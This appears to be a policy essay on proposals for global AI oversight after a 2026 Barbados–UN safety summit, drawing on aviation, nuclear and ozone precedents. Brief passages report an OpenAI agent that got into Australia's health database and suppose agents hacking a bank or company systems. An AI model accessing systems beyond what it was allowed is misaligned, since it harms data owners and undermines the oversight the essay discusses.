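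The heads of several AI firms asked the UN for regulation in September, as Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported, but the companies disagree. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceX called that month for slower development, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted to continue at full speed. It also reports that a group of American technology executives agreed to a voluntary safety code at a meeting with President Trump.

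Civil aviation has handled both problems fairly well. States signed the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency, in Chicago in December 1944. Airlines, pilots' associations and manufacturers send specialists to the panels that draft technical standards, but only governments vote on adopting them. ICAO's council of 36 states can adopt a standard by a two-thirds majority, so no single government can block it. The standard then takes effect unless most member states object, and a country that cannot follow it has to report the difference.

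Small countries save money by sharing experts. Several Caribbean states, including Barbados, belong to a regional body that helps them oversee aviation safety together. Governments could also share experts who know how to test AI models.

ICAO's rules on accident investigations would be especially useful for AI. The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft can take part. The investigation aims to prevent another accident, and courts deal with blame separately. Under a similar rule, Australia would have led an investigation into the OpenAI agent that got into its health database, American officials could have joined it, and other countries could have learned from the report.

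Aviation also shows how companies can gain too much influence. The US regulator let Boeing do much of the work of certifying its own 737 MAX, and other countries largely relied on the American approval. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Other countries could still protect themselves by grounding the planes, as China and others did before the United States.

Access to AI is harder for a state to control, because a company can offer a model over the internet without the state's permission. At Bridgetown, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier company's models in an emergency, and said it should be a condition of the sale. She also thought a company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. On its own, Barbados would struggle to insist on these terms.

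Help with travel would be a cheap first step. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay propose a trust fund for poorer countries' delegates and researchers, like the one that supports the UN's climate panel. In the UN cybersecurity talks, a few governments began paying in 2020 to train women diplomats from developing countries and bring them to the meetings. A fund like this can pay for someone to attend, but that person still needs colleagues at home who can understand a safety report.

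### What the Bridgetown summit called for

Barbados and the UN hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety. More than 250 representatives of governments, companies, AI safety bodies, universities and campaign groups took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The hosts left out military AI and planned no negotiated text. They expected a senior American diplomat and several Chinese experts to attend.

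The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the Call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also supported stronger institutions for responding to AI risks and an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but neither the Call nor these proposals bind any government.

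Guterres's framework is a separate proposal. He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a system of testing, and minimum requirements for independent oversight. allAfrica also lists basic transparency and support so that every country can carry out the measures. In his speech, Guterres asked states to "develop" the framework within a year, but he told reporters that the call was to "begin discussions" on one. Governments could easily begin discussions and say they had done what he asked.

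Gill, his technology envoy, said before the summit that countries could use the framework to build their own AI safety institutions, and that it was not a treaty or regulation. It sounds much like the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the American standards agency NIST published in January 2023 for organisations to adapt to their own needs. NIST finished it about 18 months after first asking the public for ideas, but it worked under a single government and did not have to negotiate across borders.

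Guterres has some likely supporters. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier models, up from 22 leaders in September. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government now backed the Paris Call. But joining either requires very little of a government, and the AFP story in The Express Tribune described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" because of the race between the United States and China.

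### Could states do this in a year?

| Part of the proposal | Main obstacles | How long a precedent took |
|---|---|---|
| Common safety measures | Rival tracks; one state blocking the text | Cybersecurity: 17 years from the first resolution to the 11 norms |
| A testing system | Verification; companies' control of information | Nuclear: over seven years from Eisenhower's proposal to the first inspection rules |
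| Minimum independent oversight | Verification; opposition from leading powers; companies' influence | Aviation: 55 years from the Chicago convention to compulsory audits of national safety oversight |
| Support for poorer countries | Little restraint to trade for access; lack of staff | Ozone: three years from the protocol to the agreement on a fund |

Some negotiations have gone much faster. Governments wrote the Montreal Protocol in about nine months of formal talks, after agreeing on a general convention in 1985. When the Chernobyl nuclear accident happened in April 1986, the Soviet Union failed to warn its neighbours promptly. Within five months, states adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. It took effect that October.

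The Chernobyl case is encouraging for AI incident reporting, because rival powers accepted a binding duty to report nuclear accidents during the Cold War. But that agreement followed a disaster that nobody could deny, the IAEA already existed to host the talks, and monitors abroad could detect the radiation. An AI agent that breaks into a company's systems may leave few traces that outsiders can see. Governments would also have to define an AI incident, which is harder than defining a reactor accident.

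Common safety measures are the part of Guterres's proposal that states could most realistically agree on in the coming year, if they accept a short voluntary list. Guterres wants common terms, comparable evaluations and lessons from serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*. Agreeing on terms would require no inspections and reveal few company secrets. It is less clear whether the United States would join, because it might see even a glossary as a step towards the global governance it rejects.

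A complete testing system would take longer. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want independent tests before release, with agreed thresholds for what a model can do. Governments could probably endorse the tests in a year, but they have barely started to discuss the thresholds.

They could begin instead by testing how AI models perform in local languages. In a brief on capacity-building published on 22 November, the UN's Scientific Panel found that models work much worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. To test for this, a government needs native speakers and access to a model, but not the model's weights or the company's training records. The UN's capacity-building network already has 27 centres in five regions that could share test questions and compare results. A health ministry could use these tests to learn whether a chatbot gives dangerous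 advice in the local language, but it would learn little from them about whether the same model could help someone build a biological weapon.

Independent oversight is the least likely part, because the United States and China both want to regulate their own companies. ICAO offers a milder model, because it audits governments' safety systems and leaves governments to inspect the airlines. Its audits were voluntary when they began in the 1990s and became compulsory in 1999. A similar review for AI could check whether a country has people who can test models, investigate incidents and order a company to fix a problem. Countries could volunteer for it without waiting for the United States or China, but it would not cover most of the companies that build frontier models.

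Guterres's deadline falls in late November 2027, long after he leaves office. By then, the second Global Dialogue will have taken place in May, and the Assembly session that reviews the Global Digital Compact will be under way. The Dialogue's co-chairs could include a definition of an AI incident and a list of contacts in the common understandings for that review, without setting up another negotiation.
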